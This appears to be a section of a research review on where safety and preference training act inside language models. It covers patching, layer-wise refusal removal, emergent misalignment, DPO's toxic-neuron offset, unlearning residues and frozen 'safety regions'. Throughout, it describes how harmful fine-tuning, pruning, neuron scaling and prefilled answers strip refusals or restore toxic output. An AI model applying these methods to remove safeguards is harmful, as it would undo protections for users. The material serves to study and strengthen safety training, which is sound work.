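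### Copying hidden states between two versions of Llama

In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) used activation patching, which copies hidden states instead of weights, between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B. This model has 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15. The experiment used 80 prompts from an Anthropic dataset, each with one answer that people preferred and one that they rejected. Some prompts were about harm and others about ordinary helpfulness.

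The experiment ran both models on the same text, replaced the hidden states at one layer of the base model with those from the tuned model, and let the base model finish the computation. The measure was

preference = log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. If preference rises after the swap, the copied states carried something that favours the better answer.

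Patching the tuned model's states into the base model raised preference, most of all in the middle layers. Patching in the other direction changed little. As controls, Chaudhury inserted random noise or the base model's own states, and neither had much effect. A separate analysis related the effect of patching to the distance between the two models' states at each layer. It used LASSO regression, which is designed to predict an outcome from as few variables as possible, and only layer 8 got a non-zero coefficient.

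That coefficient was −0.18, so a larger difference at layer 8 went with a *smaller* gain in preference, the opposite of what one would expect if the change at layer 8 produced the gain. LASSO also tends to select one variable from a correlated group, and the distances at neighbouring layers may well be correlated. The single non-zero coefficient is therefore weak evidence that layer 8 alone is responsible for the gain.

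The small effect of the last layers is also strange. Copying the tuned model's complete final hidden state into the base model should make their outputs match, apart from differences in the output head. If this copy barely changed preference, either the tuned model's preferences hardly differed from the base model's on these pairs, or the patch replaced only part of the state. In the first case, the large middle-layer effect would exceed the tuned model's own change in preference, and might come from mixing mismatched states.

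It also isn't clear which kind of training the result describes. The figures label the tuned model "DPO" (direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers), but the methods section says it went through supervised fine-tuning. Chaudhury acknowledges that the work covers one pair of models and a small part of one dataset. Chaudhury also measured the probabilities of ready-made answers and didn't check whether the patched model would refuse a harmful request.

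### A stronger patching test, followed by training

Lee and colleagues used patching on actual refusals, in six models from four families. They first fine-tuned each model on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, which cut refusals of the test requests from 91–100% to almost none. They then ran the original and fine-tuned versions side by side, replacing the hidden state at one layer of the fine-tuned model with the original's, for the prompt and for every token of the reply.

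Overwriting an early layer had little effect, but at a certain depth refusal returned abruptly. This happened at layers 15 to 17 in the three 32-layer models, at layer 20 in a 40-layer model, and at layers 31 and 39 in the two 48-layer models. Layer 39 is about four fifths of the way through the network, so the "middle" result doesn't hold for every model.

A hidden state at layer 17 depends on all the layers up to that point. The sudden recovery means that, by layer 17, the original model has computed enough for even the damaged upper layers to produce a refusal. It doesn't mean that layer 17 itself is responsible, or that an attacker can do no harm by training the upper layers.

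Lee and colleagues tested that by freezing every layer up to the recovery point and repeating the harmful fine-tuning on the layers above. Refusal again fell to 4% or less in all six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the depth at which patching restored refusal moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. The original attack had changed those upper layers too, but they still produced refusals when given a clean middle state. When only those layers could be trained, the fine-tuning changed them in ways that stopped refusal. The average change to each matrix still being trained grew as the team froze more of the network.

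They then trained only the last four layers, or only the first four. This is the most direct comparison of the network's first and last layers in these papers. The table gives the range over three runs for five of the models. "Unsafe" is the share of answers that Llama-Guard classified as harmful.

| Model | Refusal before | Refusal, last four trained | Refusal, first four trained | Unsafe, last four trained | Unsafe, first four trained |
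|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92–96% | 0–1% | 0–3% | 70–75% | 90–94% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 99–100% | 0–1% | 0–4% | 3–28% | 77–95% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 99–100% | 10–16% | 5–14% | 4–12% | 50–84% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 99–100% | 57–69% | 1–3% | 1–3% | 78–94% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97–99% | 1–3% | 16–30% | 0–2% | 60–74% |

The sixth model, Yi-1.5-9B, also lost most of its refusals in both cases. Training four late layers was therefore enough to remove explicit refusals from every model except OLMo-2-13B. In four of the six models, training just the last one or two layers was enough.

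The answers that replaced the refusals depended on which layers were trained, though. After training the first four layers, most answers were unsafe. After training the last four, only Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers most of the time, and Qwen2.5-14B gave almost none even though it had nearly stopped refusing. In the related experiment that froze everything up to the recovery point, 30% of answers were neither explicit refusals nor unsafe, up from 7%. About two thirds of these contained a legal or ethical warning.

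So the late layers seem to have more control over whether a model uses the words of a refusal than over whether it gives real help with something harmful. Counting refusals may therefore mislead anyone checking whether late-layer training worked. However, the experiment removed refusals, and training that adds them could have different effects.

### Installing misbehaviour with a single layer

Another way to compare depths is to test which layers, when trained, can make a well-behaved model misbehave. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can lead a model to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

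*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* trained a 48-layer model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. To study how this happens, the post trained small additions at layer 24 only.

One of the researchers briefly described results for other layers in a comment thread, without plots or exact rates for each layer. Single-layer adapters were most effective in layers 20–28. Training at layers 29, 30 and 31 could produce a model that gave bad medical advice without becoming broadly misaligned, but this worked poorly. Above layer 31, single-layer rank-1 adapters no longer worked. In a model trained with adapters in every layer, removing those in the first 12 and last 12 layers reduced misalignment by only about 25%.

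Pepe and Tipirneni ran a similar test in *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers, on insecure code, with an adapter in one layer at a time. The effect was strong at layers 21 and 41, moderate at layer 31 and essentially absent at layer 51, so effectiveness doesn't rise to a single peak in the middle layers. Layer 41 is at about the same relative depth as layer 31 of the 48-layer model, where adapters did poorly. The different data and adapter ranks (4 and 32 in this case) may explain why the results differ.

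Pepe and Tipirneni compared the average effect of the layer 51 adapter with the output head and found that it pointed towards the word "assistant" and away from "Certainly" and "Sure". The adapter had apparently changed how likely the model was to start with certain words, without making the model broadly malicious.

A single small adapter in a late layer should be weak, because few layers remain to build on its change. In a 48-layer model, a change at layer 24 passes through 24 more layers, while a change at layer 40 passes through only eight. Lee and colleagues removed refusals with rank-16 adapters in four late layers, and DeepMind trained 16 whole layers of Sparrow. The failures above layer 31 are therefore probably due to the change being so small, rather than to a general limit of late-layer training.

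It is also unclear how far these results extend beyond adapters. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), LoRA training on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned, but full fine-tuning on the same kind of data did not. Researchers disagree about how reliably emergent misalignment occurs. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a later paper from the medical-advice project, calls it robust and introduces datasets that produce it more consistently. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which retrained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with rank-1 and rank-32 adapters, disputes that it is robust.

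## What preference training leaves in place: toxicity in GPT-2 and later models

Comparing layers at different depths shows which ones can switch refusals on or off, but it doesn't show what happens to the parts of the network that produced harmful text. The most detailed evidence on this comes from experiments that made GPT-2 less toxic with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training.

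### How DPO works

Sparrow's developers trained reward models on people's choices and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) merged these two steps into one. Each training example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the starting model.

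The goal resembles Sparrow's: a high reward, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The policy that best meets this goal has a known form:

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π(y) is the policy's probability for a whole answer y, π₀(y) is the reference model's, r(y) is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the two models:

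r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β ln Z

By the preference formula used for Sparrow, the chance that people choose one of two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and the loss is

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(good) / π₀(good)) − ln(π(bad) / π₀(bad))])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

In the toy model from the first section, training moved the balance between "refuse" and "comply" by four points. With β = 0.1, that lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.51. DPO also gives each example a weight, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model shifts toward the preferred answer. Here the weight has fallen only to 0.40, so further training on this example would still change the model. With β = 1 the weight would be 0.02, and further training would change it very little. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to the reference.

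The loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to answers, so two models with identical outputs get the same loss, even if only one of them still has the ability to write toxic text.

### The toxic vectors in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked inside a model before and after DPO. (This is a third team with a first author named Lee.) They used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 4,096 neurons in each layer's MLP. The output of one of these MLPs is a sum with one term per neuron:

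MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆, where mᵢ = GELU(kᵢ · x)

Each neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v. The more the hidden state x points in the key's direction, the more of the value vector the neuron adds. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative inputs into negative numbers close to zero.

To find the neurons behind toxic language, the team trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments labelled for toxicity. It classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly. They then picked the value vectors closest in direction to the probe and multiplied them by the output head to see which words they promoted. One vector in layer 19 promotes swear words and "garbage", and one in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". All seven of the paper's examples come from layers 12 to 19.

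For DPO, the team made 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote the harmless continuation in each pair unaided and the toxic one with the probe steering it. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text, the average score from an automated toxicity detector fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

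Preference training hardly changed the weights. Every parameter, including the toxic vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value, where 1 means an identical direction. But the toxic neurons activated less strongly, because the hidden state had shifted by a fairly consistent amount before reaching them and now pointed less in the directions of the toxic keys. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset.

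The offset came from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of those changes pointed the opposite way from the offset, because most GPT-2 neurons are inactive on any given token and GELU gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation. Multiplying a value vector by a negative activation reverses its direction. Suppose 1,000 inactive neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and training moves each value vector by −0.01 along some direction. Together, these changes add 1,000 × (−0.1) × (−0.01) = 1 to the hidden state in that direction. If this lowers a toxic neuron's input from 0.8 to −0.2, its activation drops from 0.63 to −0.08, and it stops promoting toxic words.

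A high cosine similarity between the weights before and after DPO is weak evidence that an ability survived, since small weight changes can add up to a large effect, as they do here. A reversal test gives stronger evidence that DPO suppressed toxic language without removing the model's ability to produce it. When the team made just seven toxic neurons respond more strongly, toxicity returned to 0.458 and perplexity stayed at 23.3.

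### A correction from four models

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested in four models whether DPO works mainly by quietening a few toxic neurons, as the GPT-2 study could suggest. Andrew Lee worked on both studies. The team set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average activation after DPO and left the other neurons alone. If quietening those neurons were the main mechanism, this should have reproduced most of DPO's effect.

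The toxicity scores in the table come from a different detector, so the GPT-2 figures don't match the earlier ones. The last column shows a simpler treatment, in which the team subtracted one fixed toxicity vector from the final hidden state at every token.

| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons changed | Four neuron groups changed | One vector subtracted at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
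| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.310 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.335 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.350 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. These shifts partly cancelled out, because DPO lowered the toxic contribution of 52–58% of neurons and raised it in the others.

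Yang and colleagues took the neurons whose toxic contribution fell during DPO and sorted them into four groups, according to whether a neuron's value vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before training. Setting all four groups to their post-DPO activations reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in two models and nearly as much in the other two. This comparison favours the four groups because it leaves out every neuron whose toxic contribution DPO had increased.

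Much of the original account still holds after the correction. Lee and colleagues had already described an offset spread over many neurons, but they overestimated how much of the benefit came from its effect on the toxic ones. The reversal of signs also seems more important in GPT-2, where about 90% of the helpful neurons had negative activations, than in the three larger models, where about half did.

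Yang and colleagues then imitated DPO without training. They changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity. This made all four models at least as non-toxic as DPO did, although their continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped somewhat less with the real text. So a model can become much less toxic through many tiny changes.

### What this means for a late-layer fix

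Neither team trained only the late layers. Lee and colleagues suggested trying this in future work, along with adding "suppression heads", extra layers that would inhibit undesirable output. Their results and the later ones still allow a rough forecast of what training only the late layers would do.

The last column of the table is encouraging for late suppression. Subtracting a single vector after the final layer achieved 50% of DPO's toxicity reduction in Mistral, 63% in Llama, 70% in GPT-2 and 94% in Gemma. Trained late layers could compute a different correction for each prompt, so they should be able to do better than one fixed vector.

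*MetaSteer* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why such a crude method gets this far. For two candidate tokens,

ln p(good) − ln p(bad) = h · (w_good − w_bad)

where h is the final hidden state and each w is that token's row in the output head. Moving h along the difference between the rows widens the gap directly. The paper goes on to approximate DPO as the addition of one fixed vector to h. The equation is exact for a single pair of tokens, but the fixed vector is only a local approximation. It would also act on harmless requests, and so risk over-refusal.

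Late-layer fine-tuning and DPO both work by suppression, but late-layer fine-tuning would leave a stronger toxic signal in the middle of the network. In GPT-2, DPO changes the hidden state before it reaches the toxic neurons in layers 12 to 19, so they activate less. If a developer trained only the last four layers, those neurons would activate exactly as before on the same text, and the late layers would have to cancel the neurons' output.

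It isn't clear why DPO spreads its changes across layers. In an earlier study by Jain and colleagues, fine-tuning on artificial tasks produced "wrappers", local changes in the late layers. That training had no KL term, and Lee and colleagues conjecture that the KL term in DPO discourages drastic local changes. This is plausible but untested. The KL term limits changes in output probabilities, but a large change in one layer can have only a small effect on them. Sparrow's developers combined a KL penalty with frozen early layers, so a KL term is at least compatible with a late-layer change.

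Results for DPO may not carry over to other kinds of preference training either. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six methods to three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, using general data on helpfulness. They tested how easily a probe could distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. In Llama-3.2 and Qwen3, DPO and a related method, ORPO, made this harder. KTO and GRPO made it easier, and PPO and SimPO changed little. Some of these changes may simply be damage to the models, since ORPO cut Llama's score on a conversation test from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10. Even so, methods that improve behaviour in similar ways can change a model's internals differently.

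### Partisan structure behind neutral answers

Llama 3.1 8B also went through supervised fine-tuning and several rounds of DPO. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the model's representation of party politics before and after this training.

A probe trained on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress could distinguish Republican from Democratic tweets using the tuned model's hidden states at layer 18 of 32. It scored 0.935, where 0.5 is chance. This is the most direct evidence that partisan information persists after tuning, because it comes from the model that gives neutral answers.

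Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences. The untuned model often continued in a partisan voice, calling Medicare for All "a disaster for the American people" and abortion access "a right, not a privilege". The tuned model described the policy or listed arguments on both sides. The range of scores along the partisan direction shrank from 1.75 to 0.40. Five internal features that Tam had linked to partisan talking points were sometimes active in the untuned model but never in the tuned one.

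Adding two of these features to the hidden state made the untuned model's text more partisan but barely affected the tuned model's. Training seems to have greatly weakened the causal link between partisan structure and output. Tam concludes that training cut the link, but that is too strong as a general statement, because Tam also cites earlier experiments in which pushing the tuned model along the full partisan direction reversed its stance. Tam acknowledges a weakness in the comparison of ranges as well. The probe came from the tuned model, so the untuned model's scores may not measure partisanship properly. The study also covers only one model and one political system.

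### Facts that remain after unlearning

Unlearning methods train a model to forget particular facts or texts, so information left in the model is a more serious problem for them than for a method that aims only at polite answers. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) proved that a model's hidden state can retain information about a fact even when its output contains none.

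Give the toy model a third number that records a secret fact, and let the output head have zero weight on that number. Nobody can learn the secret from the output, yet it is still in the hidden state. The proof covers a more general case. Suppose that moving the hidden state in some direction changes every token's score by the same amount, give or take ε. Softmax cancels any change that is equal for all tokens. Under certain assumptions about noise,

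information in the output ≤ ε² × Var(μ)

where μ is the secret's average effect on the hidden state in that direction. The information in the hidden state has a lower limit that doesn't contain ε at all. A developer can therefore bring ε down to zero, and stop the leak in the output, without erasing anything.

The experiments showed the same pattern. After standard unlearning, the team recovered substantial "forgotten" content from intermediate layers in tests on invented author biographies, news articles and hazardous biology. For one news story, three unlearned models gave the wrong year, but the correct one, 2005, was still readable at layer 28 of a 32-layer model. The readouts had been trained on related material, so they may have contributed to the recovered answers.

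*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports a similar result with a simpler measure. Before unlearning, a classifier could identify the targeted material from late hidden states with over 76% accuracy. After two common types of unlearning, accuracy at intermediate layers was still about 67–68%.

Some unlearning seems to act as a late-layer fix. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), hidden states stayed nearly the same through the first two thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only after that. *TULIP* (2026) suggests why this leaves so much knowledge behind. Copying one hidden state from a model that had learned certain facts into a model that had never seen them let the second model produce the answer. The first model had already formed the answer at an intermediate layer, and the remaining layers only read it out. Changing those later layers can block the readout, but it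 leaves the answer in the intermediate layer.

In a counterexample from a 2025 unlearning competition, the entry described in *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) did better overall when it unlearned from later layers. Middle layers gave a better balance between forgetting and general knowledge, but later layers gave much more protection against membership inference, an attempt to determine whether a text was in the training data. The added protection outweighed the worse balance. Late changes can therefore be the better choice for some kinds of privacy, even if they leave more information that a probe can detect.

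### Recognising harm after refusal has weakened

What training leaves in place can also be useful. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data sometimes makes it refuse fewer harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such models can no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or still can but refuse less.

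One study trained probes for harmfulness on eight chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, then froze the probes and applied them to 138 fine-tuned versions of the models. Freezing matters because a new probe might find the information in a different form from the one in the original model. Compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the fine-tuned versions. One version of Ministral-8B complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

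At the last token of the request, the frozen probes scored at least 0.9987 in every version, including the most compliant. The change appeared a few tokens later. Chat software adds marker tokens after each request to mark the start of the assistant's turn, and the model computes the first word of its answer at the last of these. At that token, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% for the other versions. The requests that a model answered had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

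The near-perfect scores are partly due to the choice of test data. When the original models' probes had to distinguish requests from other sources from ordinary requests, they scored only 0.83 to 0.96, and the weakened versions kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request. A probe also can't establish that the model uses the information the probe detects.

Still, this looks like the case described in the first section, where the model represents the request as harmful but answers it anyway, so late-layer training should work. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the surviving signal could restore refusal. Their results also give a reason for caution about retraining only the last layers. The weakened and unweakened versions began to diverge between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, and in five of the eight models the change was visible by the halfway point.

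### Depth in layers and depth in tokens

Cao and colleagues found a change at one position in the text that extended over many layers. Researchers often call safety training "shallow", which can refer to depth in layers (how far a computation has gone through the network for one token) or depth in tokens (how far the model has got in writing its answer). Every token passes through all the layers, so a change that affects only the first word of the answer could come from any of them.

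Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied how far into a response the effect of safety training extends. They measured the KL divergence between models with and without safety training at each token position of harmful answers. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions in their test.

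Those opening words account for much of the effect of safety training. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the team made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot", this fell to 2.1%. Conversely, when an answer already contained the start of a harmful reply, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful completion rose from near zero to over 50%.

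*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation of why training might have this effect. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first t tokens. The training signal at position t is the covariance between hₜ and the direction in weight space that makes the chosen token more likely. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, this covariance is zero.

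Suppose an answer that starts with "Sorry" is always harmless and one that starts with "Sure" is always harmful. The first token then determines whether the answer is harmful, so the training signal there is strong. After "Sure", the second token can't change the outcome, so the signal is zero and the model doesn't learn to recover. If the second token had a one in a thousand chance of making the answer harmless, the signal would no longer be zero. But its upper limit, which grows with the square root of the variance in expected harm, would still be less than a tenth of the limit at the first token.

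Young's result about where training ends up depends on treating each position as if it had its own weights. A real model uses the same weights at every position, so learning at the first token can change the model's behaviour at later ones. The derivation also fits reinforcement learning on a model's own answers better than it fits DPO, which raises or lowers the probability of every token in a stored answer, including those after the harm is obvious.

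Neither paper locates the change in the last layers. Qi and colleagues compared output probabilities, which all the layers help to produce, and Young's equations have no term for layers. Training only early layers can remove refusals, as the earlier comparisons of depth showed, and so can training only late ones. Retraining only the late layers therefore doesn't fix alignment that is shallow in tokens, and it doesn't necessarily cause that shallowness.

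Both papers propose training the model to recover partway through an answer. Qi and colleagues trained on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made their model more robust to several common attacks. Young adds a penalty for failing to recover, and shows that in the ideal case this penalty adds a constant to the log-odds of recovery. If the constant is 4, a 1% chance of recovery becomes about 36%. The practice answers He and colleagues used to train their cheating model, described in the first section, worked on the same principle, and that repair also lasted longer.

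### Do leftovers matter if the output is safe?

There is a good case that harmful structure in a model's hidden states does no harm by itself, because people only ever see the model's output. Rafailov and colleagues want a language model to be aware of common misconceptions without asserting them, and a coding assistant to understand common mistakes without making them. Similarly, a model with no representation of harm would have no basis for refusing a harmful request. A developer would want to keep the signal that Cao and colleagues could still read.

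The objection is weaker when the model can still produce the harmful output, because safety then depends on conditions staying the same. Changing seven neurons was enough to bring back GPT-2's toxicity, and adding a few words at the start of an answer undid much of the effect of safety training in Qi and colleagues' models. Both interventions require more access than an ordinary chat window gives.

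The unlearning experiments test more directly whether cleaning up the hidden states helps. PARS, a method from Reisizadeh and colleagues, trains a model so that probes at several layers can no longer recover the forgotten text. On news articles, the original model scored 56.3 for verbatim recall. Three methods that mainly target the output cut this to 0.3 or less, but brief retraining on a small part of the material brought it back to about 40. PARS cut recall slightly less, to 0.9, but the same retraining raised it to only 26.8.

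On the invented biographies, though, PARS did no better after retraining than the best output-based method. Both scored 20.4, against 26.7 for the model before unlearning. PARS did have an advantage on the news articles, but its score of 26.8 was still nearly half of the original recall. Making a fact unreadable to one set of probes can slow its return, but it doesn't guarantee that the model has lost the fact.

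## The search for a fixed safety region in the weights

In GPT-2, preference training reduced toxicity through tiny changes spread over many neurons. Several teams have nevertheless argued that a model's safety behaviour depends on a small part of it, a "safety region". If so, a company that lets customers fine-tune its model could freeze that part and let everything else change. It could also repair the region afterwards if fine-tuning had damaged it. (A related proposal, deleting the weights that produce harmful answers, uses similar search methods.)

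### How researchers look for the region

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for single weights scattered through the network. They gave each weight w a score called SNIP, which comes from research on shrinking networks:

importance = |w × (slope of the loss with respect to w)|

A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.02 scores 0.01, roughly how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. The team averaged this score over harmful requests paired with refusals, and separately over ordinary instructions.

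Deleting the weights with the highest safety scores cut Llama-2-7B-chat's average accuracy on six general tests from 58% to about 35%, because many of those weights also matter for ordinary language. The researchers therefore kept every weight that also scored highly on ordinary instructions and deleted only the rest, less than 3% of all weights. The model then refused almost no harmful requests, and its accuracy stayed above 50%. Removing directions from each weight matrix instead of single weights raised compliance with harmful requests to 71% with no loss of accuracy.

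*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), by Shen Li and three co-authors, proposes a second candidate, a band of consecutive layers. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, which audits it and three others. The method first compares the model's hidden states for pairs of questions. In the earliest layers, the states for a harmful and a harmless question are about as similar as those for two harmless questions. A gap between the two kinds of pair then opens over several layers and levels off. The layers where it widens give the band's rough location.

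To find the band's exact edges, the method multiplies the weights in a candidate band by a constant and counts refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. It then extends the candidate band one layer at a time. Refusals should rise while the added layers belong to the true band and fall once they don't. The published band is layers 6–14 in Llama-2-7B-chat and 6–12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both include layers 8–11, which restored the most refusals in the transplant experiments on other models.

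Li and Kim (2024) looked for whole neurons and gave a reason to expect that few would be enough. Their *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* starts from the observation that a model able to fulfil a harmful request already has the necessary knowledge and reasoning. Safety training then only has to teach it the choice between fulfilling and refusing, along with some standard wording for refusals. Such a simple choice should need only a small part of the network.

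Li and Kim scored each neuron by how much its activation varied over a dataset, multiplied by the squared length of its outgoing weights. They then ranked the neurons by their score on harmful requests minus their score on ordinary instructions. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they classified 1.3% of neurons as critical for safety alone, 13.3% as critical for ordinary tasks alone and 14.8% as redundant. The remaining 71% or so were "complex" neurons that serve both purposes. Removing the neurons critical for safety alone raised the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse from 18% to 84% without a system prompt, while general accuracy fell by only 1.3 points.

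These deletion results are good evidence that refusal depends on the selected parts. They don't show that preserving those parts is enough to preserve refusal, because refusal may depend on other parts too.

### What freezing achieved

Wei and colleagues found that freezing the weights with the highest safety scores barely helped. They froze these weights in Llama-2-7B-chat and fine-tuned the rest on a few harmless examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model then failed to refuse.

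| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Fine-tuning on 50 harmless examples undid most of the refusals, even with two thirds of the weights frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights.

Li and Kim got a much more encouraging result. They fine-tuned three models on larger datasets: Alpaca, a similar instruction dataset called Dolly, and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The table gives the share of answers to harmful requests that GPT-4 put in its worst category.

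| Model and data | Before | Nothing frozen | Critical units and 6% more frozen | Critical and all complex units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.3% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dolly | 3.0% | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Alpaca | 18.8% | 70.0% | 58.8% | 54.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 18.8% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 62.8% |

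Freezing about 7% of Llama-2's units prevented more than half of the safety damage from fine-tuning on Alpaca, and the model still learned the new task. But the best result came from freezing about 72% of the model, which is hard to call a small region. The benefit on Mistral was slight, though Li and Kim point out that its safety training was weak to begin with.

Li and Kim attribute their success to working with whole neurons, whereas Wei's team used single weights. But Li and Kim's test was easier. Both teams fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on Alpaca and looked for refusal phrases in its answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. With nothing frozen, Wei's model failed to refuse 94% of the requests, while Li and Kim's failed to refuse only 5.3%. Li and Kim's frozen units had far less damage to prevent, so the two results may not conflict.

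Li and Kim also compared freezing their units with freezing other regions. After Alpaca training with nothing frozen, Llama-2 gave unsafe answers to 18.4% of harmful requests. Freezing 28.1% of its parameters lowered this to 8.2% when they froze their own units and 12.1% when they froze layers 6–14. In a separate comparison with about 7% frozen, the rate was 12.1% for their units and 12.4% for a similar share of neurons chosen by a rival method, SafeNeuron. Freezing different sets of parameters can therefore preserve some of a model's safety, at least when the training data is harmless.

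### Freezing against harmful data

In a harder test of the published safety layers, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers while freezing the layers that Shen Li's team had recommended for each model. Refusal rates fell from above 92% to between 0% and 19%. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere preserved refusal about as well. The original tests had used ordinary instructions or data that planted a secret trigger, so this result limits the earlier claim without contradicting it.

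With fewer harmful examples, freezing the early layers preserved refusals much better than freezing the late ones. After fine-tuning on five harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused at most 5% of harmful requests if every layer could change. It refused 91–96% with layers 0–17 frozen, about as many as before training, but only 16–24% with the last 18 layers frozen. OLMo-2-7B showed the same pattern at 25 examples, refusing 95–98% with early layers frozen and 30–50% with late layers frozen.

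In Llama-3.1-8B, the protection from freezing layers held at ten harmful examples but had collapsed by 25. Lee and colleagues also mixed harmful examples into ordinary training data. When 5% of the data were harmful, the model with frozen layers still refused 74–92% of harmful requests and learned its new task. At 15%, it refused only 8–14%. Freezing the right layers could therefore help a customer whose data contain a few harmful examples by accident, but an attacker can overcome the protection by adding more.

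### Ten datasets, ten regions

If safety has a fixed location, different collections of harmful requests should all lead to it. Li and colleagues tested this by running each search on ten collections, one from the method's original paper and nine sampled from a large public dataset. They measured overlap as intersection over union:

overlap = (components in all ten regions) / (components in at least one region)

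Wanda, another score that Wei's team used, multiplies a weight's size by the typical strength of its input. NLSR searches for critical entries in LoRA adapters. The table covers three to four models per method. Ten identical regions would score 1. The last column leaves out components that also matter for ordinary instructions.

| Method | What it selects | Overlap | Overlap without ordinary-task components |
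|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Adapter entries | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The 0.01 comes from NLSR on Mistral-7B. NLSR's other two models scored 0.39 and 0.45. But adapter entries are a poor basis for comparison, because different pairs of LoRA matrices can multiply to the same update.

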